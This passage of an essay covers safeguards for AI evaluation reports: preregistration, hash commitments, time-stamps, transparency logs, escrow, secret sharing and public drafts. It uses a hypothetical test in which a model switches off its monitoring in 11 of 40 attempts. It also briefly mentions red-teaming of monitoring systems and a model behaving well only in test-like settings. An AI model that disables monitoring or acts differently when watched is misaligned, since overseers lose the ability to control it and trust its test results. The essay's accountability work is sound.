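| Tests | 8 tasks, 5 attempts each; every attempt counts unless the test computer crashes | Dropping awkward attempts |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for ten days, with the same tools as Marlow's staff | Making a half-hearted attempt and calling the model safe |
| Threshold | Monitoring is inadequate if the model succeeds in 4 or more of 40 attempts | Moving the line after seeing the score |
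| Earlier tests | Marlow ran a similar test in February and has not shared the result | Registering only after a good preview |
| Power to block or redact | Marlow may redact listed security details within 30 days | A quiet veto |
| Report date | 30 April, or a cancellation notice with a reason | Endless delay |

Elicitation is the work testers put into getting a model to show what it can do, by improving the instructions, adding tools, giving it more attempts or training it further. Drug trials have no close equivalent. A model that fails a dangerous task after one quick attempt might succeed after a week of effort, so a developer can get a reassuring score by not trying hard. A registry entry that specifies the effort in advance lets readers judge whether a low score is good evidence that the model can't do the task.

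The threshold matters most when the result is bad. Marlow's model succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts, well over the threshold of 4. If Marlow later says that anything under 12 is acceptable, readers can see that the threshold set beforehand was lower. Four might be a poor choice, but critics can object to it before they know whom it will hurt.

If Tern can fill in only a few fields, it should choose the question, the responsible party and the report date. These take five minutes to write and are enough for an outsider to tell if the report is late.

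Tern needs Marlow's permission to post the entry, because a standard confidentiality clause may cover even the fact that the test is happening. The easiest solution is to attach the entry to the contract, so both sides agree to it before work begins. Carro and colleagues suggest that their protocol could serve as the requirements for an evaluation contract.

Marlow may reasonably want to keep an unreleased model secret. The entry could then describe "an unreleased model from one of four developers" and name the four. Outsiders could still ask Tern for the report on 30 April, but they would have less leverage over Marlow, which could let the other three developers share the suspicion until Tern added Marlow's name to the entry.

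### Objections from how AI testing works

Much of the best safety work begins without a clear hypothesis. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems could not have listed the vulnerabilities in advance. But the systems, the three-week period and a date for the report would have been easy to register. Such an entry doesn't specify outcomes in advance, but it keeps the more basic protection of letting people know the work happened.

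Registration also doesn't forbid changes. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about a similar idea for statistical prediction, argues that choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. It proposes that researchers begin with questions they can answer before they look for patterns in the data. An evaluator could likewise register the purpose of a test and leave the methods open. If Tern finds something unexpected, it can publish that too, labeled as exploratory.

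A public entry could also spoil the test. If Tern posts its eight tasks on the web, developers may include them in the training data for their next model, which may then do well from memory. Tern can instead keep the tasks private and publish their number and type, along with a hash of the tasks so it can later prove it didn't swap them. Marlow would still know roughly what the test covers and could train its model to leave monitoring software alone. That would be welcome if the model then behaved the same way everywhere, but the test result would be misleading if the model behaved well only in situations that looked like Tern's test.

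Marlow might also replace its model twice in a month, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Tern can ask for a frozen copy. If Marlow withdraws that copy, Tern can amend the entry, report what it has found so far and start again on the new version.

Researchers can also register a rule for choosing models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried this as a remedy for p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the one they like. The researchers first explored 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations of each. On 25 March 2026 they registered their protocol and a rule that future models would count if they were mid-tier conversational models from the same four companies, excluding small and special-purpose versions. The first eligible release, Grok 4.20, became the confirmatory test.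 They then tested whether the result lasted in five later models.

This design takes advantage of the speed of AI development. Researchers can explore freely on today's models, and within weeks there is a new one they have never used. The design suits questions about models in general, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know within days whether a particular model is safe to release.

The hardest problem is that companies can test informally before they register. A drug trial is difficult to rehearse in secret because it usually takes years and involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, but an AI test may take one engineer an afternoon. Marlow's staff could run the test on Tuesday, then register it on Wednesday if the score was good or forget about it if not. The registry would then fill with successes, and Marlow would look more trustworthy than it would with no registry.

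The registration form's field for earlier tests helps a little, particularly if lying in it has consequences. US law on clinical trials already allows penalties for knowingly submitting false information. Readers could also give more weight to tests by outside evaluators, who have fewer chances to try a test on an unreleased model before registering it, although the developer can try it for them before inviting them in.

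A better solution is to take away the choice of what to register. Before training a model, a developer could publish a list of tests it will run on the finished version, with a report date tied to the launch. Outsiders would then expect a score for every test on the list, whatever the company had seen in preliminary tests, and a gap would be as conspicuous as the one in the last row of the first table. Only a law could force a reluctant developer to publish such a list, but customers could ask why one company had a list and its rival didn't.

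A developer could still test half-trained versions and adjust the model until it passed. Some of those adjustments would make the model safer, but others would only raise its scores on the listed tests. The list would therefore need new tests periodically, preferably chosen by someone other than the developer, who would be tempted to pick easy ones.

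## Time-stamps, sealed commitments and escrow

A registry entry records what Tern planned to do, but not what it found. At first, the result is only a file that anyone with access to Tern's computers can change or delete. Tern could protect it by publishing it at once, but may have to keep it confidential for months while Marlow reviews the draft or repairs the fault. Tern can use simple cryptography to commit to the report's content and date immediately and reveal the text later. This doesn't ensure that the text survives and comes out, so people use escrow for that.

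### Sealing a report

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. So Tern could publish the hash of its report today and the report itself next year, and readers could hash the report and check that the two hashes match.

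This is unsafe if the report is easy to guess. Suppose the file contains only the sentence "The model switched off its monitoring in 11 of 40 attempts." An outsider who knows the standard wording can write out all 41 versions, from 0 to 40, hash each one and see which matches. This takes a computer less than a second. Tern can prevent it by adding a long random number, r, to the report, m, before hashing:

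c = H(r, m)

H is the hash function and c is the commitment. Tern publishes c and keeps r and m secret. The outsider would also have to guess r, which is infeasible if r is long enough. To open the commitment, Tern reveals r and m, and anyone can check that H(r, m) equals c. If Tern loses r, it can't open the commitment, even if it still has the report.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that it leaks nothing about the message, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages. Hiding protects whoever wants the report kept confidential, and binding protects readers from an author who changes the text.

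Anthropic used commitments in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. More than 99% of them were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Withholding the details was clearly justified, but it left readers with little way to check the claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws and attacks, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

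Anthropic later built a public ledger of such hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each hash, and they do not include a random number. Leaving it out probably does no harm here, because the technical descriptions are long and hard to guess, but it would be a serious mistake when hashing something as short as a test score.

A developer can also commit to a model or its training data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) proposes that companies publish such commitments, which a regulator could later ask them to open. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an auditing procedure in which a company commits to the model it submits so that it can't quietly switch to another one afterwards. But the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could adjust the model to pass. Tern would do better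 to get Marlow's commitment before showing Marlow the tasks.

### Proving the date

A hash proves that a document hasn't changed since it was hashed, but it doesn't prove when the hashing took place. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own sealed plans. Tern could write and hash a report in June and claim it did so in January, so someone else has to vouch for the date.

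The simplest arrangement is a time-stamping service. Tern sends it the hash, and the service adds the date and signs the result without seeing the report. But Tern could bribe the service, or someone could hack it.

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes methods that make it infeasible to give a document a false date, even if the time-stamping service colludes with the customer. In one, each certificate includes a hash of information from the one before it, so inserting a false certificate for January would require the service to change every later certificate, and other customers already hold those.

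Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain the principle. To show that a document existed before a certain moment, its author must cause a publicly observable event that depends on it, such as a newspaper printing its hash. Including something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices, shows that the document was written after a certain moment. Tern mostly needs the first kind of proof, because a critic is more likely to suspect it of writing the report later than it claims.

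Some AI researchers already use time-stamps to show that they planned a study before they saw the results. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that ties hashes to the public record of Bitcoin transactions. This worked for most steps of the study, but three were time-stamped 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to rely on the study's own logs for the order of events.

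*LuthorSQL* (2026) relied on its own records throughout. It hashed its plans, but the times come from its private repository, and it first stored one plan together with the results. Several of its experiments produced a result less than ten minutes after registration. AI experiments can be so quick that even an honest researcher who uses an outside time-stamp may end up with a record that shows the result before the plan. Waiting for the time-stamp to be confirmed before starting the experiment prevents this.

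*Evaluation Cards* suggests that evaluation reports mention any hashes of unpublished plans, which would at least tell readers that there is something to check.

### Public logs and certificate transparency

Time-stamps are useful only while people can find the published hashes. Tern could delete a hash from its own website. A public append-only log is safer because people can add entries, but outsiders can detect if one is removed or changed.

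The best working example is certificate transparency, which protects websites. When someone visits their bank online, the browser checks a certificate, a file in which a certification authority vouches that the site is genuine. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Certificate transparency followed, and authorities now record the certificates they issue in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they didn't ask for.

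*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes each log as a hash tree. For example, a log holding seven reports, numbered 0 to 6, first hashes each report. It then hashes the results in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5), leaving report 6's hash unpaired. Next, it combines the first two pairs into one hash, and the third pair and report 6 into another. Finally, it combines these two into a single hash, called the root, which depends on every word of all seven reports.

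To prove that report 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the hashes of report 2, of the pair 0–1 and of the group 4–6. A reader hashes report 3, combines the result with these three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. With a million reports, the proof would need only about 20 hashes. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, so anyone who wrote down yesterday's root can catch a deletion.

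A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted party. Using several logs run by organisations with different interests would help, and so would comparing the roots that different people have received.

People also have to read the log. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs a log itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed these until outsiders told it in September 2025. Its alerts did not work for certificates of this type, and it had too many entries to check by hand. Fina said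 it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse.

Cloudflare also admitted that it was lucky the certificates were in a log. Many browsers reject a certificate unless at least two logs have recorded it, so authorities that want their certificates to work on websites have to use the logs. But most of the programs that use this kind of certificate don't check whether it has been logged.

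Laurie and colleagues note that the same technique could log any kind of data, so a log of AI findings would be easy to build. Giving a reluctant developer a reason to use it would be harder, because no customer's software rejects a model whose test results are missing from a log. A government could create a similar incentive by refusing to buy models without logged evaluations.

### What a seal proves

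Once someone opens a time-stamped commitment, it proves that an exact text existed by a certain date. It does not prove that the text is true or complete, or guarantee that anyone will ever reveal it. If Tern's count of 11 is wrong, the commitment preserves the wrong count. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty".

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, has the same limit. It lets people detect whether anyone has modified, deleted or reordered the entries, but it explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. That would be a problem in Tern's test, since a model that can switch off its monitoring might also be able to cut off the recorder.

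Seals can still settle some disputes despite these limits. If someone leaks Tern's report along with r, a journalist can check it against the commitment, and Marlow can't plausibly call it a forgery written later. Time-stamped drafts would also have helped the investigators at NASA by showing when the wording of a press release changed, though not who changed it or why.

An author can also cheat without breaking the cryptography. Suppose Marlow writes two risk assessments of its new model, one reassuring and one alarming, and seals both on the same day. It can then open the reassuring one if nothing goes wrong, or the alarming one if the model causes an incident, to show how seriously it took the danger. Either way, the commitment checks out. Marlow could do the same with genuine results by sealing twenty test reports and opening only the five that make it look good.

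The remedy is a public log of all Marlow's commitments, so that readers can see Marlow has opened only one of two and ask about the other. This works only if Marlow can't post the second commitment under another name, so readers should ignore any commitment that was not on Marlow's official list from the start. The list should also give a date by which Marlow will either open each commitment or explain why it hasn't.

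Anthropic's ledger comes fairly close to this. On 2 November 2026 it listed 7,349 commitments, according to Anthropic (2026). The company never removes a hash, and it marks the entry if it withdraws the finding. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so outsiders who want a reliable date need their own saved copies of the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, though many may be duplicates or false alarms.

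Publishing a count of sealed findings also doesn't force anyone to reveal them. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity's review for the security company VulnCheck, found that about three weeks after the ledger's launch, ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed, and another 168 would reach it within a month. There may have been good reasons for the delays, since Anthropic's policy allows extensions while maintainers work on a fix. But Garrity also found that the policy gives different deadlines in different places, which makes it hard to tell when Anthropic is late. Garrity could count the overdue findings only because Anthropic had published the ledger, so a company that sealed nothing could not have been criticized in the same way.

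### Escrow and what triggers release

A commitment is useless if Tern loses the report or a court forbids Tern to open it. In escrow, the author deposits the document with someone else, who releases it when an agreed condition is met. The holder might be a university library, a law firm, a newspaper or a foreign regulator. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) observe in *Information Escrows* that escrow agents in practice have little discretion and mostly follow instructions.

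The simplest condition for release is a date. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI models a test called First Proof, using problems from their own unpublished research. Scientific American reported that they uploaded encrypted solutions in advance and arranged for them to become readable just before midnight on 13 February. Nobody could look up the answers during the test or accuse the mathematicians of changing them afterwards.

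An incident can also trigger disclosure. Ayres and Unkovic retell the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a clinic in Denver where patients addicted to cocaine could write letters confessing to their drug use. A doctor, for example, might address the letter to the state medical board. The clinic kept the letter in a safe and mailed it if the patient failed a random drug test. Marlow could similarly deposit its internal risk assessments with a regulator, who would open them if one of its models did serious damage. This would make it harder for Marlow to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. But Marlow's lawyers might respond by keeping damaging findings out of the assessments.

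| Trigger | Advantage | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Needs no judgement | The report comes out even if the flaw is still dangerous |
| A vote of the holders | Can take account of circumstances | Someone puts pressure on the voters |
| An incident | People pay attention | The report comes too late to prevent the incident, and holders may argue about what counts |
| A missed check-in by the author | Works if the author is in prison or dead | A forgotten password releases the report, while an author under threat keeps checking in |

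For most evaluations, a release date is probably the best choice, perhaps with a rule that lets the holders vote to postpone it once if they publish a reason.

### Splitting a key among several holders

A single holder can lose the report, leak it or give in to pressure. Tern can reduce these risks by encrypting the report, storing copies in several places and dividing the key among several people. The standard way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

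Suppose the key is the number 7. Tern picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the line has the values 10, 13 and 16, and Tern gives one value to each of three holders. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing any result by 17 and keeping only the remainder.

Any two holders can recover the key, because two points determine a line:

- The first and second see that the line rises by 13 − 10 = 3 per step, so at x = 0 it was at 10 − 3 = 7.
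- The first and third see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is again 3 per step, and also get 7.
- The second and third get a rise of 16 − 13 = 3. Going back two steps from 13 gives 7.

One holder alone learns nothing about the key. The first holder knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would have to be 10. If the key were 12, the slope would have to be 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and since Tern chose the slope at random, all 17 remain equally likely. Real systems use enormous numbers instead of 17, and they use curves instead of lines if three or more holders must cooperate to recover the key.

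A holder can sabotage the recovery by supplying a false share. If the third holder gives 15 instead of 16, the first and third will calculate a key of 16. The report won't decrypt properly, so they will know something is wrong, but they may need the second holder to find the right key.

The number of holders who must cooperate should depend on whether a loss or a leak would be worse. Suppose each of three holders independently has a 10% chance of losing their share and a 10% chance of leaking it.

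| Shares needed to open the report | Chance that nobody can open it | Chance that it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of three makes both failures less likely than trusting one person, who would have a 10% chance of each. Requiring all three is risky even for experts. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, could not read the results of its election because one of three trustees had lost their key. It reran the election and required only two of the three keys.

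The calculation is valid only if the holders are independent. If all three live in the same country, one court may be able to order them all to hand over their shares or forbid them from using them.

### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle needs no holders. Tern encrypts the report and publishes a puzzle whose solution is the key. The puzzle is designed to take a computer a long time to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed such a puzzle in 1996. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a published number n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help.

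Tern needs a shortcut to create the puzzle without doing all the squarings itself. If n = 77 and the puzzle takes ten squarings, the solver starts from 2 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Tern knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so it can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4, the remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. If n is large enough, nobody else can find the two factors in a reasonable time.

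A time-lock puzzle sets the amount of computing needed to open it but can't guarantee a date. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019, after roughly three and a half years of computing. A puzzle meant to last six months might take three months on a faster processor, or never be solved because nobody starts on it. Tern also can't stop people from solving the puzzle if it discovers that the report would help attackers. Time-lock puzzles are therefore a poor main plan, though they could be a reasonable backup if all the holders might disappear.

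### Escrows that wait for a second report

Sometimes people keep quiet because nobody wants to be first. Ayres and Unkovic's main example is sexual harassment, where the first accuser is often alone in facing attacks on their credibility, and others come forward only afterwards. They propose an escrow that holds an accusation until at least one other person accuses the same individual, then forwards the accusations to the authorities. Matching accusations are more convincing because depositors don't know whether anyone else has already made a deposit, so the second accuser can't simply have copied the first.

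Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that the main drawback is that some deposits will never find a match, so a complaint that someone would otherwise have made openly could stay in escrow. They therefore want depositors to keep the right to go ahead alone. They think such escrows are most useful where people report too little and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

Callisto, an American nonprofit, applied the idea to reports of sexual assault. Its first version, for universities, let students record what had happened to them and name the perpetrator. The system sent their reports to the university only if another student named the same person, as described in Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. A later version sends matches to a lawyer, who helps each survivor decide what to do.

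Callisto reported that 10% of the records in its escrow had matched another record since 2015, and 15% in the 2017–2018 school year. It also found that survivors who visited its website were six times more likely to report an assault to their school or the police than survivors who didn't. This is weak evidence that Callisto increases reporting, because people already considering a report are more likely to visit the site. Dordulian Law Group's *Callisto*, a law firm's blog post about the later system, gives a much lower match rate of about 1 in 40 survivors. That system is open to anyone in the US with a university email address, so its users may be spread across more campuses, making matches less likely. At any of these rates, the great majority of deposits had no match.

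The match rate depends heavily on how many people take part. Suppose five engineers at Marlow know that managers are softening test results. The chance that at least two of them make a deposit is 8% if each has a 10% chance of doing so, and 47% if each has a 30% chance.

A nonprofit called Psst runs an escrow of this kind for employees of technology companies, including AI developers. Employees deposit encrypted accounts of their concerns, and Psst connects people with similar concerns, who can then go to a journalist, legislator or regulator as a group. Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that in August 2025 Psst's staff still matched people by hand while an algorithm was in development. Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes software that Harvard researchers built for Psst. The software first checks that the depositor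 is an insider, then keeps the account locked until enough other accounts about the same company and subject arrive.

Matching suits some AI findings better than others. An accusation that managers interfere with results becomes much more credible when a second person makes it independently. Tern's result of 11 in 40 doesn't need a second accuser, because the test logs are evidence in themselves. There may also be no other team that has run the test, in which case a matching escrow could hold the result forever.

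### How escrow fails

Courts can open an escrow early, even if the holder has promised to keep it sealed. Boston College recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, who understood that the recordings would stay confidential until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting on a British request, demanded some of the interviews, and after a long legal fight the college had to hand over part of the collection. The case also shows that storing a document abroad doesn't guarantee its safety, because governments help each other with investigations. A holder with only one share of a key can't reveal the report even under a court order, but a court with power over the author can still demand that the author hand it over.

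Encrypted copies can also be read too soon. In 2011 an encrypted file of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables was circulating online when readers realised that a book about WikiLeaks had printed the password. WikiLeaks then published all the cables, including names that newspapers had removed. Spreading encrypted copies widely protects a report against deletion, but nobody can recall the copies if the key leaks. Tern should therefore omit attack instructions and similar details from the deposited version.

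Depositing a report may break the law or a contract. If Tern has promised not to show Marlow's confidential information to any third party, giving the report to a library breaches that promise, even if the library never opens it. A hash reveals nothing about the report's content, but a dated hash under Tern's name may reveal that a test took place, which Marlow may also have the right to keep secret. An official who deposits a classified report may be committing an offence. Whistleblower rules determine whether an employee who deposits a report without permission has legal protection.

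Depositors can also reveal their identity by accident. Psst warns visitors not to use a work computer, or a phone with their employer's software on it, because the employer may be able to see what they are doing. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains that logging in through a service such as Facebook can reveal a whistleblower's identity to the company that runs the service.

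Tern can avoid most of the legal trouble by negotiating the escrow before the test begins. The contract would name the holders, allow Tern to deposit the report on the day it is finished, and instruct the holders to release it if Marlow has not listed its redactions within 30 days. Marlow has less reason to object than it might seem, because it could prevent the holders from releasing anything by listing its redactions on time.

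## Early drafts and archived copies

Escrow suits a report that has to stay secret for a while. If Tern's report doesn't need to, Tern can protect it more simply by sharing copies. It can publish an early version, as scientists do with preprints (papers posted online before journal review) and government agencies do with drafts for public comment. Libraries and volunteers can then archive copies that neither Tern nor Marlow can delete.

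Releasing an early draft makes a report more embarrassing to suppress. While the report exists only on its authors' computers, a manager can stop it by never approving it, and outsiders may not learn that it existed. Once a draft is out, the manager has to publish the report, withdraw it or alter it. People will ask about a withdrawal, and anyone who kept the draft can compare it with the final version.

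Preprint servers help by keeping each dated version of a paper. An author can usually withdraw a paper, but the earlier versions stay readable beside the withdrawal notice. Betty Dong's contract would have forbidden her from posting a preprint of her thyroid study in 1994. If she had been able to post one, doctors would have had the results even if the threat of a lawsuit still kept the study out of *JAMA*.

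### The Climate Science Special Report

A 1990 law requires the US government to publish a National Climate Assessment every four years. The first volume of the fourth assessment, the Climate Science Special Report, was half finished when Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The report was going to say that humans were warming the planet, an idea Trump had repeatedly dismissed.

The authors opened their third draft to public comment on 15 December 2016, five weeks before the new president took office. On 21 December, a committee of the National Academies, an independent body that advises the government on science, began its own review. Both dates come from a letter to the committee by Kuperberg (2017), who ran the government's climate research program. The timing was at least partly deliberate. Tamara Dickinson, who had worked in President Obama's science office, said in Government Executive's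 *Trump Administration Quietly Releases Intact 13-Agency Climate Change Report* (2018) that they released the draft before the handover "so everyone knew what the latest science was". Sundt describes the early submission to the Academies as further protection.

The government took the draft offline after the comment period. By then the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, had downloaded it from the Environmental Protection Agency's site, according to Fox News' *Debate over leaked climate change report released by NYT*.

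After two more rounds of revision, the fifth draft went to the agencies in July 2017 for final approval. Some agencies now had leaders who rejected its conclusions. In August, *The New York Times* published a story about the report, based at first on the third draft, and a day later it posted a leaked copy of the full fifth draft. Inside Climate News' *Speaking Truth to Power on Climate Change* reports that the newspaper had to correct its claim that it was making the report public for the first time, because the third draft had been publicly available at the Internet Archive since January.

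The leak was still useful, because the third draft was a poor baseline for spotting political edits. Almost every page of that draft changed before publication, after reviewers made hundreds of comments. The leaked fifth draft was dated 28 June, after the scientific reviews had ended. Any difference between it and the published report had to come from the last four months before publication, when political appointees could have altered the text.

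The government published the report on 3 November 2017. All the major findings of the leaked draft were unchanged, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Climate Science Report Receives Varied Levels of Interest*, and Snopes (2017) cites a similar judgement by *The Washington Post*. Both versions called it "extremely likely" that humans were the main cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. David Fahey, a government scientist and one of the lead authors, said nobody had interfered politically with the report's scientific messages.

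Kuperberg's letter describes changes the authors made after the Academies' review. They lowered their confidence in a finding about tornadoes from "high" to "medium", and strengthened a finding about the Arctic to say that a human contribution was virtually certain. They also corrected a passage that had misrepresented a study of thawing permafrost. When the committee said they were too confident about trends in heavy rainfall, the authors disagreed and explained why. One would expect honest review to produce changes in both directions, with reasons. But the letter only summarises the changes, and the replies to individual comments stayed in the program's files, so anyone who wanted to check the other changes needed the drafts.

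It is harder to know whether the drafts are why the report came out intact. Roston and Flavelle say in *How the Trump White House Wound Up Releasing Dire Climate Report* that months of circulating public drafts had made tampering "politically perilous". John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, told them that blocking the report would have harmed the administration more than releasing it did. But Holdren was guessing about his opponents' motives, as were most of the others who said this.

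Eos' *Experts Ponder Why Administration Released Tough Climate Report* offers rival explanations. Rosina Bierbaum, who ran the White House science office for part of 2001, said the office's new political leaders made clear early on that they didn't want to interfere, because they knew how much trouble censoring climate science had caused President George W. Bush. The energy expert Frank Maisano thought the administration had calculated that few voters cared. The law also required a report of some kind. The public draft probably helped, since it would have made any censorship easy to show, but nobody can say how much.

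The White House still played the report down, publishing it on a Friday afternoon with a statement stressing the remaining uncertainty. It released the assessment's 1,656-page second volume on the day after Thanksgiving in 2018. That attempt to bury the news failed, and the volume made the front pages of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

### The National Nature Assessment

Trump's second administration was much more willing to stop such reports. In April 2022, President Biden ordered the first assessment of the state of nature in the United States. According to the University of Georgia's *Putting America's nature on the record*, when Trump returned to office in January 2025 the public had seen only a detailed outline, which the authors had released for comment the previous autumn. The first full draft was due within weeks when the government cancelled the project.

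On 30 January the director, Phil Levin, emailed the team that their work had been discontinued. Einhorn (2025) reported in *Trump Killed a Major Report on Nature* that Levin wrote to the authors from a personal account the same day, saying the work was "too important to die". The government deleted the project's web page, but journalists reconstructed the original timetable from an archived copy, as Reader Supported News describes in *After Trump Killed a Report on Nature, Researchers Push Ahead With Release*.

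Levin left the government and carried on with about 125 researchers who weren't federal employees. They raised more than $3 million, mostly from foundations, to rehire administrative staff and pay for a review by the National Academies. In March 2026 they released an 868-page draft under a new name, the Nature Record, and invited comments until the end of May. These details come from Einhorn's *Nature Report, Killed by Trump, Is Released Independently*. The draft estimates that 34% of the country's plant species and 40% of its animal species are at risk of extinction.

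The team planned to publish the final version online in autumn 2026 and as a book the following year. The government's timetable had also aimed for late 2026, so on that schedule the cancellation would barely delay the finished report, though it did strip the report of its official status. When asked whether the administration would read the draft, a White House spokesman replied with a general statement about cutting wasteful grants.

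The project survived partly because nearly all the authors were volunteers with jobs elsewhere, summarising research that other people had already published. They could lose their sponsor and still have their evidence. Tern is in a weaker position because if Marlow closes its accounts halfway through a test, Tern can't finish the test even with a foundation's money.

The table compares four US government reports that were unfinished or unpublished when a new administration arrived.

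| Report | What the public had seen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Science Special Report (2017) | A full draft | The government published it with its major findings unchanged |
| National Nature Assessment (2025) | A detailed outline | The government cancelled it, and the authors published a draft themselves |
| Sixth National Climate Assessment (2025) | No draft | The government dismissed the authors |
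| Report on the CAMLIS exercise (2025) | Nothing | It never appeared |

The four cases fit the idea that public drafts protect reports, but they are too few to establish it. The only success came under Trump's first administration, which was more cautious about climate science than the second. The sixth climate assessment shows that a legal duty to publish isn't enough by itself. The same 1990 law applied to it, but in July 2025 RealClimate's *National Climate Assessment links* (2025) reported that no work on it was under way.

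### What early release costs

Early drafts contain more mistakes than final reports. Anyone who quoted the third climate draft on permafrost in January 2017 repeated an error that the authors later fixed.

Mistakes in early drafts can be dangerous. In November 2020 a group in Egypt posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasites, cut deaths from Covid-19 by about 90%. Other researchers included it in their reviews of the evidence, and people took the drug. In July 2021 the server withdrew the preprint, after a medical student in London had found copied text and inconsistent data. The student could find these problems only because the preprint was public, but by then it had been misleading people for eight months.

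False alarms are a particular worry with AI. Suppose Tern posts a draft saying that Marlow's model switched off its monitoring in 11 of 40 attempts, then discovers that in three of the 11 a faulty cable had cut the connection. The corrected figure of 8 of 40 is still over Tern's threshold, but Marlow's lawyers now have a real error to talk about, and newspapers may keep printing the old number. Tern can limit the damage by checking the main figure before releasing anything and leaving less important parts, such as the comparison with other models, until later.

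Publishing a draft can also break a contract. If Marlow has 30 days to review Tern's text and Tern posts it on day two, Marlow can sue or refuse to work with Tern again. The parties would do better to put the comment draft in the contract. After Marlow's 30 days, Tern would publish a version marked as a draft, and anyone could send in corrections before the final report.

Authors also need to be able to make mistakes in private. US agencies can usually refuse information requests for internal drafts that come before a decision, on the grounds that officials will write less frankly if they expect strangers to read every version. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a first draft private, but the same rule also lets an agency hide a report that it never finishes. If authors release one complete draft at a set point, as the climate scientists did with their third, they can still argue in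 private before then.

### How an archive captures a page

A draft is little help if the only copy is on its publisher's website. Web archives make copies with a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. It starts from a list of addresses and requests each page much as a browser would. It stores what the server sends back, including the page and its headers, short technical notes that give details such as the file type and when the file last changed. The archive adds the address and the exact time of the visit. The crawler then collects the page's images and follows its links to more pages.

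The archive stores what it captures in large container files, indexed by address and date, so a reader can request a page as it looked on a particular day. The archive sets the date, which makes it more convincing than one the author typed at the top of a report, though a hash in a public log is stronger evidence.

Crawlers visit most pages only occasionally. If an archive captured Marlow's system card on 3 March and again on 20 March, and the two copies differ, a reader knows only that Marlow changed it at some point in those 17 days. If Marlow changed it twice, the archive has no copy of the version in between. Anyone can ask the Internet Archive to save a page immediately, and Tern should do this whenever it cites one of Marlow's documents.

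For finished reports, a repository is more reliable. Zenodo, a free repository run by the European physics laboratory CERN, gives each deposit a DOI, a permanent identifier that other people can cite. A corrected report normally gets its own DOI, and the old version stays available. If someone has to withdraw a file, Zenodo leaves a page in its place noting that the file existed and why it was removed. Zenodo promises to keep deposits for as long as CERN exists. A DOI alone is only a pointer that the publisher can redirect when a document moves, and it doesn't preserve the document if the publisher goes out of business without leaving a copy elsewhere.

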